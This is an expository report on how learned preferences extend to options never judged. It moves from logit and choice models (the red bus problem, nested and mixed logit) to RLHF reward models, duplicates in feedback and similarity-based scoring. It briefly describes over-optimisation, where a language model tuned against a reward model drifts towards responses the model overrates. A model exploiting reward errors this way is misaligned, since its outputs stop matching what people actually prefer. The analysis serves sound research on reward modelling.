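# Extending learned preferences to options never seen in feedback

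## What it means for a preference to cover an option nobody has judged

Preference learning means estimating what people value from their recorded choices or ratings. A transport planner can estimate, from commuters' choices between car and bus, how much a minute of travel time matters to them compared with the fare. A developer of a language model, a program that writes text in response to a prompt, can ask people which of two replies they prefer and estimate from many such answers what makes a reply good. An *option* is anything people can choose or score, such as a product, a travel mode, a reply or an action. *Feedback* is the recorded choices, comparisons or ratings.

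People who estimate preferences often want an estimate for an option that is missing from the feedback. The economist Daniel McFadden, who developed much of the statistical method, recalled in Access Magazine that he wanted an "acid test" of whether his models could forecast demand for an entirely new mode of transport. In the early 1970s he set out to forecast use of the Bay Area Rapid Transit railway (BART), which was still under construction in San Francisco. The problem is routine with language models, because nearly every reply they write is one that no judge has read.

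### From choices to scores

The usual starting point is to split the value of an option into a part the analyst can describe and a part the analyst cannot. As Train explains in *Logit* (2012), a textbook chapter, the value of option *j* to person *n* is

$$U_{nj} = V_{nj} + \varepsilon_{nj}$$

where V is a formula with some unknown coefficients (so much per minute, so much per pound of fare) and ε covers everything else, which the analyst treats as random. The person picks the option with the highest U. If the random parts are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer tail on the right, then the probability of choosing *j* from a set of options is

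$$P(j) = \frac{e^{V_j}}{\sum_k e^{V_k}}$$

This is the logit formula, which Luce first derived in 1959 without random errors by assuming that the ratio of two options' probabilities does not depend on which other options are available (independence of irrelevant alternatives, or IIA). Marley then showed that Gumbel errors lead to the formula, and McFadden proved the converse in 1974.

With only two options the formula reduces to

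$$P(1 \text{ over } 2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(V_1 - V_2)}} = \sigma(V_1 - V_2)$$

which is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952. Equal values give a probability of one half. A lead of one point gives about 0.73, and a lead of two points about 0.88.

From here on, this report uses an invented example in which judges have compared three replies to the same question. Reply A contains 2 correct facts in 100 words, reply B has 5 in 200 words, and reply C has 8 in 300 words. Based on the comparisons, A scores 0, B scores 1 and C scores 2, so judges pick C over A about 88% of the time. Scores of 10, 11 and 12 would fit equally well, since the formula uses only the differences between scores. The size of a point is also a convention. In an exposition of these models, Heiss notes that multiplying every total utility, including its random part, by the same positive number changes no choice, so the analyst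 has to fix the unit, normally by setting the spread of the random errors.

### Reward models and their uses

A reward model applies this method to text. It is a function r(x, y) that takes a prompt x and a response y and returns a number rating the response. Developers usually build one from an existing language model, which already encodes a good deal about meaning. *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 textbook, describes the common design as a single-number output on top of the language model's network.

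The training data are triples of a prompt, the response that a judge preferred (y⁺) and the one the judge rejected (y⁻). Training adjusts the network to make this quantity small on average:

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y^+) - r(x, y^-)\big)$$

The loss is 0.13 if the preferred response scores two points higher than the other and 2.13 if it scores two points lower, in which case the next adjustment pushes the two scores towards the right order. Zhao (2026) calls this logistic regression on reward differences in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, not on how good either response is in absolute terms.

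Developers then apply the function to new text. The simplest way is best-of-n sampling: the language model writes n responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the system returns the top one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) the developer goes further and tunes the language model itself so that it tends to write responses with high scores. A penalty, weighted by a number β, discourages it from drifting far from the original model. Zhao derives the ideal result of this tuning:

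$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Each response's new probability is proportional to its original probability, π_ref, times a factor that grows exponentially with its score. With β = 1, if the reward model overrates a response by two points, that response becomes about 7.4 times as likely, relative to other responses, as it should be. A mistake on an unseen response therefore directly affects what the language model writes, and hard optimisation can push the model towards responses with such mistakes (over-optimisation).

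Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024) remark in *RLHF and IIA* that fewer than a hundred thousand bits of human feedback have greatly improved models pretrained on trillions of bytes.

### Why feedback alone cannot settle the score

In its original form, the Bradley-Terry model cannot score an item that has never been compared. It rates a fixed list of items, such as chess players, with one number for each. *ResponseRank*, a 2025 paper on reward modelling, states the classical result that the comparisons determine these numbers, up to a shared constant, provided that a chain of wins leads from any item to any other. No such chain reaches a player who has played no games, so the comparisons cannot determine that player's number. In RLHF, practically every item is a particular response to a particular prompt that appears only once, so developers fit a function of the items' features instead. *Rethinking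 Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) traces this approach to Springall, who in 1973 modelled ability as a weighted sum of features.

A function of features does give every new option a score. The trouble is that many functions agree on the judged options and disagree elsewhere. In the example, facts and words rise together from A to B to C. Take the scoring rule

$$s = a \cdot \frac{\text{facts} - 2}{3} + (1 - a) \cdot \frac{\text{words} - 100}{100}$$

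A, B and C score 0, 1 and 2 for any value of a. A padded reply with 2 facts in 300 words scores 2(1 − a). If people care only about facts (a = 1), it scores 0, the same as A. If they care only about length (a = 0), it scores 2, the same as C. If they like facts and dislike length (a = 2), it scores −2, worse than anything they have judged. Another million comparisons among A, B and C would measure their scores more precisely but would not narrow down the value of a.

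In Zhao's more realistic example, a judge prefers a cautious medical answer to a shorter one that omits an important caveat. Nobody can tell from that choice how much the judge valued caution or brevity, or how the same judge would compare two longer answers. Many varied comparisons narrow this down, but only for the kinds of answers they cover.

Comparisons may also fail to reveal the true values of options that people did judge. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, a theoretical paper from 2026, writes the log-odds of choosing option i over option j as β_ij(v_i − v_j) + η_ij, where v is true value, β_ij is how much attention the judge pays to the difference, and η_ij is a default, a pull towards one option regardless of its value. For any proposed values v, some set of defaults makes the equation match the observed choices perfectly. So neither more passive comparisons nor a bigger reward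 model can recover the true values unless the analyst restricts attention and defaults. This is a worst-case result, since it allows every pair a separate default. Ordinary Bradley-Terry training takes the other extreme, assuming full attention and no defaults.

### What fills the gap

If feedback does not fix the score of an unseen option, the score must depend partly on something else, such as the form of the model. McFadden's survey *Quantal Choice Analysis* (1976) distinguishes attributes that the analyst values generically, with one coefficient for all options, from attributes with an "alternative-specific" valuation, which have a separate coefficient for each option. Suppose a planner has data on commuters' trips by car and bus. If the planner fits a single coefficient for a minute of travel, it also applies to a train that does not exist yet. If the planner uses the same data to fit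 separate coefficients for minutes in a car and minutes on a bus, the model has no coefficient for minutes on a train.

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) isolated this effect in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* by training two kinds of reward model from the same language models, with the same data and loss. The explicit kind scores a response by taking a weighted sum of the hidden representation, the list of numbers with which the network encodes the whole text. The implicit kind scores a response by how much more probable the response has become since training began. The prompts asked whether the model agreed with a statement, and the team wrote four agreeing replies as the preferred responses and four disagreeing ones as the rejected responses. Both kinds of model ranked all the original replies correctly. On paraphrases, the explicit models were still right every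 time, but the implicit models were right about 2 per cent of the time, far worse than chance.

According to their analysis, this happens because each training step raises an explicit model's score for an unseen reply if that reply's representation is closer to that of the preferred text than to that of the rejected one, and texts with similar meanings tend to have similar representations. An implicit score depends on the particular words, so making one wording more probable can make another wording of the same idea less probable. The test used only eight handwritten sentences, but experiments with a large set of chat comparisons showed the same pattern with a smaller gap. The advantage did not extend to mathematics and code, where implicit models trained on chat did as well as explicit ones or better.

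The other source is the description of the options, which in a reward model comes mostly from the language model it was built on. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, discuss two reward models that one developer trained on the same preference data, one starting from Google's Gemma and the other from Meta's Llama. Each model scored every word-piece in its vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The Gemma-based model scored variants of "Love" highest, while the Llama-based model scored variants of "Freedom" highest. One-word answers like these are presumably rare in preference data, so the starting model can have a large influence on their scores.

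The team then trained their own pairs of reward models with identical settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the Gemma and Llama versions narrowed early but stopped narrowing about a third of the way through training. Closing the gap took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more, and even then models built on a third family, Qwen, still differed from both. So a large amount of feedback can override the starting description, at least on the two dimensions of value they followed, agency (such as "freedom") and communion (such as "love").

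Scores that the feedback leaves undetermined are not necessarily random. Hasanaliyev, Alberti and colleagues point out in *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing* (2026) that comparing replies to the same prompt leaves the general level of scores for that prompt arbitrary. Yet they could predict a language model's average score on a prompt from the prompt alone. For one reward model, a simple linear predictor explained between 46 and 59 per cent of the variation, depending on which language model wrote the replies. They suspect that this regularity comes from building reward models out of pretrained language models. An unseen option may therefore get a predictable score that owes little to any judge, so a smooth pattern of scores is poor evidence that the feedback covers that option.

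### How good it is, and what its arrival changes

A new option raises two questions that are easy to confuse. The first is how good the option is, which calls for a score. The second is how people's choices among the old options change once the new one is available, which calls for a set of probabilities. In an example from Xu and colleagues, only the first question is easy. A system guesses a person's favourite pet, and people are evenly split between "dog" and "cat". Someone then adds the answer "feline", which means the same as "cat" and so deserves the same score. But with three equal scores, the logit formula gives each answer a third, so the share for "dog" drops from a half to a third even though nobody's preference has changed.

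The question that matters depends on how the learned preference will be used. A planner forecasting demand for a new railway needs to know where its passengers will come from. Best-of-n sampling requires only the scores, because it returns the highest-scoring reply.

### Four kinds of new option

New options differ in how they depart from the judged ones. Four new replies, added to A, B and C, show the main cases:

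| New reply | Correct facts | Words | Kind of novelty |
|---|---|---|---|
| C in other words | 8 | 300 | Near-duplicate |
| Padded reply | 2 | 300 | New combination |
| Long reply | 14 | 500 | Out-of-range option |
| C, plus a command that it runs on the user's computer | 8 | 300 | New attribute |

A near-duplicate is an option that people value as much as one already judged. Similar wording is not enough, because the reply that runs a command has exactly the text of C and may be worth far less. A new combination has attributes that all appeared in the feedback, but never together. For example, judges have seen a reply with 2 facts (A) and one with 300 words (C), but none with both. An out-of-range option has more or less of a known attribute than any judged option had. A new attribute is a property that no judged option had, such as running a command. The scores of A, B and C contain no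 direct information about how much running a command matters, or even whether it makes a reply better or worse.

These labels depend on which attributes the analyst lists. If the list also includes words per fact, the padded reply is out of range as well as a new combination, because it has 150 words per fact and the judged replies have 37.5 to 50. If the list contains only facts and words, the reply that runs a command has the same entries as C and will get C's score. Similarly, a reward model that reads only the text of a reply cannot take the command into account if it leaves no trace in the text.

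Two rules for scoring such options appear in both the economics and the machine-learning work. Similarity-based extrapolation scores a new option by the scores of the judged options closest to it. Attribute-based extrapolation learns a value for each attribute and adds up the values of those the new option has. The explicit reward models in Razin and colleagues' experiment partly fit both descriptions. Their score is a weighted sum of hidden numbers, and training sets the weights so that an unseen reply scores higher for resembling preferred replies and lower for resembling rejected ones.

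## New options that duplicate old ones: the red bus and blue bus problem

Suppose half the commuters in a town drive to work and half take a blue bus. The bus company then adds a red bus with the same route, fare and timetable. If nobody cares about the colour, half the commuters should keep driving and a quarter should take each bus. The logit formula instead predicts that a third will drive and a third will take each bus.

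The economist Gerard Debreu raised this objection in 1960, in a review of Luce's 1959 book, with an example about Beethoven and Debussy. *The Invariant Proportion of Substitution Property (IPS) of Discrete-Choice Models* (Steenburgh, 2008) lists later versions, including one about a pony and a bicycle in a 1965 chapter by Luce and Patrick Suppes. The bus example comes from McFadden's *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior*, which was a working paper in 1972 and a book chapter in 1974.

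The red bus is a near-duplicate and, as with "cat" and "feline", the mistake lies in the forecast rather than the score.

### Where the error comes from

Bierlaire, in *Nested logit*, a set of lecture slides, derives the error from a model in which travel time is the only recorded attribute. The car and the bus take equally long, so they have the same value V. With the car and the blue bus on offer,

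$$P(\text{car}) = \frac{e^{V}}{e^{V} + e^{V}} = \frac{1}{2}$$

and with the red bus as well,

$$P(\text{car}) = \frac{e^{V}}{e^{V} + e^{V} + e^{V}} = \frac{1}{3}$$

Bierlaire points out that, by this calculation, a city could raise public transport's share of trips from 50 to 66 per cent by painting some of its buses a different colour.

IIA forces this result. If we divide the car's probability by the blue bus's, the sum in the denominator cancels:

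$$\frac{P(\text{car})}{P(\text{blue bus})} = e^{V_{\text{car}} - V_{\text{blue bus}}}$$

The right-hand side doesn't depend on the red bus, so the ratio of drivers to blue-bus passengers must stay at 1 after the red bus arrives. The two buses also have equal values, so each of the three options gets a third. In reality, the ratio should rise to 2.

IIA rests on the assumption that the random part of each option's utility, ε, is drawn independently. For the buses, Bierlaire notes, ε includes fares, comfort, convenience and frequency. The two buses have all of these in common, so a commuter who dislikes the blue bus for some unrecorded reason will dislike the red one just as much. Because the logit model gives the red bus its own draw of ε, it predicts that some people who had turned down the blue bus will take an identical red one. This forecast is wrong if ε consists mainly of lasting tastes.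 It would be right if ε consisted of momentary slips that affect each option separately, because some drivers would then choose the second bus by accident.

### What IIA makes possible

A logit model also relies on IIA to forecast a new option's share. The ratio between the new option's share and any old option's share depends only on their two values. Once the new option's value is known, the logit formula gives its share, P_new, and every old option keeps the same fraction, 1 − P_new, of its former share. *Intro 8*, a chapter of Stata's statistics manual, gives an example in which people are twice as likely to drive as to walk. If a new bus service takes a quarter of all trips, then under IIA half are by car and a quarter on foot, so the ratio is still two to one.

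That calculation requires no information about whether the bus is more like a car or more like walking. This is very convenient for a railway that has not opened, as with BART in the early 1970s, because past choices contain no direct evidence about which existing options it resembles. But the method gives the same answer even when the resemblance is obvious. Wise and Hausman (1978), in *A Conditional Probit Model for Qualitative Choice*, granted that the logit model was attractive for its simplicity but called IIA "quite unrealistic in many choice situations". They proposed a probit model, which uses normally distributed random parts and lets them be correlated, so that two buses can share the same unrecorded advantages. Rodríguez observes in lecture notes that whether the other options really are irrelevant depends very much on the nature of the choices.

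Replies A, B and C from the earlier example have scores of 0, 1 and 2, which imply logit shares of 9, 24 and 67 per cent. If we add a paraphrase of C, also with a score of 2, the shares become 5 per cent for A, 15 for B and 40 for each version of C. The two versions together have 80 per cent, although people who liked A or B have no new reason to switch. A forecast of which reply users will pick could therefore be wrong by 13 percentage points, but a best-of-n system is unaffected because it only selects the reply with the highest score.

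### Nested logit: putting similar options in a group

The nested logit model repairs the error by sorting options into groups, or *nests*. It treats a commuter's decision as two logit choices, first between the car and the bus, and then between a blue bus and a red one. The value of a nest is what a person can expect from the best option in it:

$$V_{\text{nest}} = \lambda \ln \sum_{k} e^{V_k/\lambda}$$

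The number λ lies between 0 and 1. It measures how independent the random parts of the options in the nest are, and their correlation works out as 1 − λ². For two buses that each have value V, the formula gives V + λ ln 2, so the car's share is

$$P(\text{car}) = \frac{e^{V}}{e^{V} + e^{V + \lambda \ln 2}} = \frac{1}{1 + 2^{\lambda}}$$

| λ | Correlation between the buses | Car | Each bus |
|---|---|---|---|
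| 1 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.48 | 0.26 |
| near 0 | near 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

At λ = 1 the model is an ordinary logit and makes the same error. As λ approaches 0, the second bus adds nothing to the appeal of taking a bus, and the car's share stays at one half.

If people have already chosen among all the options, the analyst can estimate λ. Bierlaire uses 2,544 choices among three kinds of flight: non-stop, one stop with a single airline, and one stop with a change of airline. With the two one-stop flights in a nest, the estimate of λ is about 0.55, which means a correlation of 0.70. Adding this one parameter raises the log-likelihood, a measure of fit, from −1,635 to −1,614. Twice the improvement is 42, well above the 3.84 needed to reject the plain logit at the 5 per cent level. If all three flights had equal values, the estimated model would give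 the non-stop flight 41 per cent of the passengers, compared with 33 per cent under the logit.

A new option is harder, because the analyst has to pick its nest before anyone has chosen it. Suppose a new train has the same value as the car and the bus, and λ is 0.5. If the train belongs with the bus, as public transport, the car keeps 41 per cent of commuters and the bus falls to 29 per cent. If it belongs with the car, perhaps because both appeal to people in a hurry, the bus keeps 41 per cent and the car falls to 29 per cent. The analyst cannot tell which nest is right from choices between cars and buses, and cannot estimate λ from them either unless one of the nests already contained two options.

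### Mixed logit: letting tastes differ

In a mixed logit model each person follows the logit formula, but the coefficients vary from person to person. The share of option *i* is the average over the population:

$$P_i = \int \frac{e^{V_i(\beta)}}{\sum_j e^{V_j(\beta)}}\, f(\beta)\, d\beta$$

Here β is a person's set of coefficients and f describes how common each set is. The integral usually has no exact solution, so a computer draws many values of β at random, applies the logit formula to each and averages the results.

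Suppose that half the commuters value any bus 4 points above the car and the other half value it 4 points below. With one bus, the car's overall share is 50 per cent. Adding a second, identical bus lowers the car's share from 1.8 to 0.9 per cent among bus lovers and from 98.2 to 96.5 per cent among bus haters. The car's overall share is then 48.7 per cent, close to the correct 50. IIA holds for each person but fails for the population, because the red bus draws most of its passengers from the blue bus.

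This works only because the model has an attribute for being a bus and lets people differ in how they value it. If the analyst leaves that out, the car's share drops back to a third. Brownstone and Train (1999), in *Forecasting new product penetration with flexible substitution patterns*, cite a proof by McFadden and Train that a suitable mixed logit can approximate, as closely as one likes, any model in which people pick the option with the highest utility. The proof shows that a suitable list of attributes exists, but the analyst still has to find it. Mixed logit handles new options more easily than nested logit because the analyst chooses the attributes only once. Each new option's similarity to the old ones then follows from its description, so nobody has to assign it to a nest.

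### Electric cars in California

Brownstone and Train compared these models on alternative-fuel vehicles, which were hardly on sale at the time. Their data came from a survey that asked households in urban California to choose among hypothetical vehicles. Each question described three vehicles, each using a different fuel (petrol, methanol, compressed natural gas or electricity) and offered in two body types. The analysis used one answer from each of 4,654 respondents.

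Brownstone and Train fitted a standard logit and then a mixed logit with four extra random terms. Two of these terms let people differ in their attitudes to electric and natural-gas vehicles, and the other two in how much they cared about a vehicle's size and luggage space. The relative values of attributes barely changed. Ignoring signs, the ratio of the price coefficient to the driving-range coefficient was 0.529 in the logit and 0.511 in the mixed logit. The ratio of range to acceleration was 0.489 in both. They conclude that a standard logit may be good enough for estimating what people would pay for an attribute.

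Luggage space is an exception in their estimates. Per unit of each attribute, as they measured them, it is worth 1.4 times as much as range in the logit and 3.3 times as much in the mixed logit. It is one of the attributes whose value the mixed logit allows to vary from person to person, so the agreement between the models is less reassuring for attributes on which people disagree.

The forecasts of substitution differed more clearly. Suppose a small electric car joins a market of petrol cars of all sizes. The logit predicts that it will take the same proportion of buyers from large petrol cars as from small ones, while the mixed logit predicts that it will draw disproportionately from small petrol cars. If a large methanol car follows, the mixed logit predicts that it will draw more heavily from large petrol cars than from small ones. It also predicts that the methanol car will draw more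 from petrol cars than from the electric car, because the model's random terms treat petrol and methanol as similar. Brownstone and Train report the direction of these shifts but give no percentages. Even the direction matters for policy, because an electric car saves less fuel and prevents less pollution if it mostly replaces small cars.

The study has no sales figures to show which forecast was right. The mixed logit fit the survey answers better, with a log-likelihood of −7,375 compared with −7,392. But Brownstone and Train also fitted a second mixed logit, in which people differed in their sensitivity to price and several other attributes. It fit the answers almost as well as the first, yet predicted considerably less switching away from large cars when their price rose. In this second model, people who buy expensive large cars tend to care little about price. So choices can be enough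 to estimate the value of attributes fairly well without determining how people would substitute one option for another, much as the comparisons of A, B and C did not determine the value of a padded reply.

Flexibility can also introduce errors. In an early version of the second model, the price coefficient followed a normal distribution, so some simulated households preferred to pay more. That model predicted that a 20 per cent rise in the price of large petrol cars would increase the share of households choosing a large, expensive one. Brownstone and Train switched to a distribution that kept the effect of price negative for every household.

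### A restriction that the common repairs keep

Steenburgh objects that nested logit and some other standard repairs remove IIA but keep a related restriction. He imagines three laptops. Laptop A is light and slow, C is heavy and fast, and B is halfway between them on both counts. Making B lighter makes it more like A, so a larger share of its new buyers should come from A, whereas making it faster should draw a larger share from C. In a nested logit, the share from A is the same for both changes, so if 70 per cent of the buyers B gains by being lighter come from A, then 70 per cent of those it gains by being faster do too.

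Steenburgh calls this the *invariant proportion of substitution*. It arises because a change in B affects the other laptops only through B's total value. For any attribute x of laptop B,

$$\frac{\partial P_A / \partial x}{\partial P_B / \partial x} = \frac{\partial P_A / \partial V_B}{\partial P_B / \partial V_B}$$

and the right-hand side does not depend on which attribute x is. Probit models have the same property if the analyst fixes the correlations between options regardless of their attributes. The designer of a new railway who uses such a model will find that a lower fare and a shorter journey draw the same proportion of their extra passengers from cars, whatever the truth is.

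Mixing different kinds of people can hide the restriction. Steenburgh supposes that salespeople are twice as responsive to weight as scientists, that scientists are twice as responsive to speed, and that salespeople lean towards A and scientists towards C. Across the whole market, a lighter B draws 57 per cent of its new buyers from A and a faster B draws 43 per cent from A, which looks sensible. Within each group, though, the share drawn from A is still the same whether B gets lighter or faster. This seems to be a minor problem for predicting market totals and a bigger one for predicting what a particular person will do.

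Steenburgh suggests removing the restriction altogether by using models in which the random parts of two options' values become more correlated as the options' attributes become more alike. Another possibility is to let an option's value depend directly on the attributes of rival products, but the resulting model may no longer describe people who pick the option they value most.

### Duplicates in the feedback for reward models

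In the bus problem, the values are correct and only the forecast is wrong. Duplicates do more harm if they are present when a model learns its scores. Xu and colleagues show how this can happen in RLHF when judges choose from more than two responses.

Suppose that 60 per cent of people prefer one idea and 40 per cent prefer another. Each query shows two wordings of the first idea and one of the second. People who prefer the first idea have no reason to favour either wording, so they split evenly. The three responses receive 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 of the choices. To reproduce these shares with the logit formula, training has to place the second idea above the first by

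$$\ln\frac{0.4}{0.3} \approx 0.29$$

and RLHF would then push the language model towards the idea that most people like less. If each query had shown one wording of each idea, the shares would have been 0.6 and 0.4, and the first idea would have led by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

Xu and colleagues prove more generally that, of two such ideas, the popular one gets the lower score if its share of wins in mixed queries, which include both ideas, is smaller than its share of the responses in them. If a language model already writes the popular idea 80 per cent of the time, their formula implies that the idea supplies on average about 66 per cent of the responses in mixed queries with four responses. A majority of 60 per cent is then too small to give it the higher score. The more often the model already writes the popular idea, the larger the majority has to be. With two responses per query,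 each idea supplies exactly half of the responses in every mixed query, so any majority is enough.

They also tested the effect on a real reward model, using the question "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?" OpenAI's GPT-3.5 wrote short answers and its successor GPT-4 wrote more informative ones. GPT-4 also acted as the judges, and was told to prefer informative answers 70 per cent of the time and concise ones the rest of the time. They trained the reward model on 800 queries. When each query contained one short answer and one informative one, the reward model picked the preferred answer in about 70 per cent of test pairs, which is about the best any fixed ranking of the two kinds of answer could do with such judges. When each query contained one short answer and three informative ones, accuracy fell below the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

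The result matches the arithmetic. Three informative answers that split 70 per cent of the choices get about 23 per cent each, less than the single short answer's 30 per cent. This is limited evidence about real training, because the experiment used one prompt (others reportedly gave similar results), simulated judges and queries that contain near-duplicates by design.

Ordinary pairwise training largely avoids this failure. Xu and colleagues say that the flaw is "not pronounced" when developers fit a reward model to pairs and then optimise its score. The flaw matters more for feedback from products that offer several suggestions at once and record which one the user takes. For such data, they suggest converting each choice into several pairwise ones, but warn that this may have its own flaws. The conversion does not help in their three-message example. If we count the chosen response as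 beating each of the other two, the second idea wins four pairwise comparisons for every three that the first idea wins, so it still scores 0.29 points higher. The converted data does not record that someone who chose one wording of the first idea would also have preferred the other wording to the second idea. Asking judges to rank all three responses would preserve that information.

Using pairs also doesn't prevent the problem if a training method uses the language model's own probabilities as its scores. Xu and colleagues analyse one such method, *inclusive learning*, which is meant to reflect the variety of opinion in a population. Given a 60/40 split between two ideas, it makes each wording of the first idea 1.5 times as probable as each wording of the second. If the first idea has 10 equivalent wordings and the second has n, the first idea's total probability is 15/(15 + n). This is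 the correct 0.6 when n is 10, but only 0.13 when n is 100. Xu and colleagues expect such methods to favour long answers, because these can usually be reworded in more ways than short ones.

### Giving duplicates less weight

Pairwise training has its own weakness when judges disagree. In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) construct a population of three groups that rank three options, here called X, Y and Z, in different orders. The table gives the proportion of judges who prefer the row option to the column option, counting an option as winning half the time against itself.

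| Option | Against X | Against Y | Against Z | Average | Average after someone adds a copy of Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Y | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Z | 0.55 | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.48 |

When judges compare every pair equally often, Bradley-Terry training ranks options by their average win rate. X scores highest at first. Adding a copy of Z gives Y another opponent it usually beats and X another it usually loses to, so Y moves into first place even though nobody's opinion of X or Y has changed. The effect depends on disagreement between the groups. If all the judges had the same underlying values and differed only by Bradley-Terry noise, one set of scores would fit every pair, and repeating a pair would not change the scores.

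Procaccia and colleagues propose weighting each judged option by how unlike the others it is. They represent options as points in a space, for example by using the lists of numbers with which a language model encodes texts. An option's weight is the fraction of the space that lies closer to it than to any other judged option. In their illustration, the judged options are three corners of a square, with weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. When they add a fourth option very close to the third corner, those two options have a combined weight of 0.42, and the other two corners fall to 0.34 and 0.24. Training multiplies the importance of each comparison by the weights of both options in it, so a copy mostly divides its original's influence and adds little. In the example above, Z and its copy would each have half of Z's original weight, and X would stay ahead.

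Procaccia and colleagues prove that adding a copy changes the scores by an arbitrarily small amount if the copy is close enough to the original, provided that people's values change gradually across the space. They also tried the method on descriptions of Paris. A language model wrote the descriptions and simulated three groups of judges who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. Under standard training, romance had the highest average score in the original data, but art did after they added near-copies. With the weights, the averages stayed roughly the same.

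The repair requires a developer to choose the space and the measure of distance, and its guarantee depends on how good that choice is. A distance based on text would treat reply C and the version of it that runs a command as copies. The method also gives a large weight to any response far from all the others, which could be an original answer or a garbled one. The proof assumes plenty of comparisons for every pair, but in practice a generated response often appears in only one comparison. Procaccia and colleagues suggest grouping similar responses first, which still requires deciding what counts as similar. They make no claim about how common harmful duplicates are in real data.

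Scores can be wrong even when adding copies of an option doesn't change them. Another of their results is that no training method can recover the average values of a mixed population from pairwise choices alone. For example, two thirds of choices would favour Y over X if everyone valued Y 0.69 points higher, or if half the people valued it 6.9 points higher and the other half 0.69 points lower. Y's average lead is 0.69 points in the first population and 3.1 in the second, although both produce the same feedback.

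### The voting condition with the same name

Voting theory also has a condition called independence of irrelevant alternatives, and research on reward models uses the term in both senses. The logit model's condition is about the ratio between two options' choice probabilities. The voting condition applies to rules that turn many people's rankings into one collective decision, and it requires the collective choice between two options to depend only on how each person ranks those two.

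A reward model can satisfy the first condition and violate the second. Once its scores are fixed, the logit ratio between two responses doesn't depend on which other responses are available. But the scores themselves may depend on which other options the judges compared. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) test for this dependence in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*. In their example, two people prefer red to blue and three prefer blue to red, so blue wins. When green is added, the first two people rank it between red and blue, and the other three rank it last. Nobody has changed their mind about red and blue, but red now wins 7 of the 15 pairwise comparisons, blue wins 6 and green wins 2. Bradley-Terry training therefore gives red the highest score.

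The team generated 2,048 comparisons from each version of this population and used them to train copies of a small language model to name a favourite colour. Models trained with standard RLHF almost always answered blue when there were two colours and red when there were three. The team compared this with a method that approximates a *maximal lottery*, a rule that picks options at random with probabilities chosen so that no other set of probabilities would beat it in majority contests. If one option beats every other by a majority, the rule always picks it. The model trained this way answered blue in both cases.

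This problem differs from the red bus problem because green does not duplicate red or blue. The answer is also less clearly wrong. Everyone ranks red first or second, while two of the five people rank blue last, and some voting rules favour a broadly acceptable option over one preferred by a narrow majority. Maura-Rivero and colleagues side with the majority, and they note that maximal lotteries are also immune to copies of existing options.

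Neither property helps to evaluate a response that nobody has compared with anything. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, point out that voting theory normally assumes that voters have ranked all the relevant candidates, whereas reward learning has to use candidates' features to generalise from a small number of them. Generalising in this way can violate even very weak requirements. They prove that when scores are a weighted sum of features, Bradley-Terry training can rank one option above another even though every voter prefers the second. A maximal lottery also requires generalisation, because it is calculated from the proportion of people who would prefer each response to each other one. For a new response, a model has to estimate those proportions from people's judgements of other responses.

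## Scoring a new option by its similarity to judged ones

Similarity-based extrapolation scores a new option using the judgments already made about similar options, much as a homeowner estimates what her house might sell for from the sale prices of similar houses.

The simplest version, the nearest-neighbour rule, copies the score of the single closest option. Gilboa, Lieberman and Schmeidler (2006), in *Empirical Similarity*, give the house example and propose averaging over all the judged options, with more weight on the closer ones:

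$$\hat{y}(x) = \frac{\sum_i s(x_i, x)\, y_i}{\sum_i s(x_i, x)}$$

Here x is the new option's list of attributes, y_i is the score of judged option i, and s is a positive number that shrinks as the distance between the two options grows. One natural choice is s = e^(−d), with

$$d(x, x') = \sqrt{\sum_j w_j\,(x_j - x'_j)^2}$$

where w_j sets how much a difference in attribute j counts. The average has the same form as a kernel estimator, a standard statistical tool, as Gilboa, Lieberman and Schmeidler point out in *A similarity-based approach to prediction* (2011).

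### The measure of distance

The padded reply from the earlier example has 2 facts, like A, and 300 words, like C. Its score depends on the unit of length:

| Unit of length | Distance to A | Distance to B | Distance to C | Nearest-neighbour score | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hundreds of words | 2.0 | 3.2 | 6.0 | 0 | 0.26 |
| Single words | 200 | 100 | 6.0 | 2 | 2.00 |

Counting single words multiplies the weight on length by 10,000, so the difference in facts hardly matters and C becomes the closest reply.

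Gilboa and his co-authors suggest estimating the weights instead of choosing them, by finding the values that best predict each judged score from the other judged scores. This can work if the judged options vary enough, but A, B and C do not. Each differs from the next by 3 facts and 100 words, so we can estimate only the sum 9w_facts + w_length (with length in hundreds) from their scores. If that sum is 10, as in the first row of the table, the padded reply can still score anything from 0.04, with all the weight on facts, to 1.96, with all of it on length.

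Duplicates cause problems here too. Gilboa and colleagues note that if every judged option appears twice, the best-fitting similarity function gives weight only to identical options, because each option's copy predicts its score perfectly. A function estimated from such data would be of little use for scoring a new option.

### Trends

The long reply, with 14 facts in 500 words, is closest to C in either unit, so the nearest-neighbour rule gives it 2. The weighted average gives it 1.96, with length in hundreds. From A to B to C, the score rises by one point for every 3 facts and 100 words, and continuing that pattern would give the long reply 4. A weighted average cannot reach 4 because it never exceeds the highest score it includes. Gilboa and colleagues call this an obvious weakness of their method, which is not designed to identify trends.

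A score of 4 might also be wrong, since readers may lose patience between 300 and 500 words. But the lower score isn't based on knowledge of readers' patience, as a reply with 140 facts in 4,700 words would get 1.96 too. The limit also applies to low scores, where it is more worrying. An average of judged scores cannot fall below the lowest of them, so a reply far worse than anything the judges saw would score at least as high as A.

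### Gaussian-process preference learning

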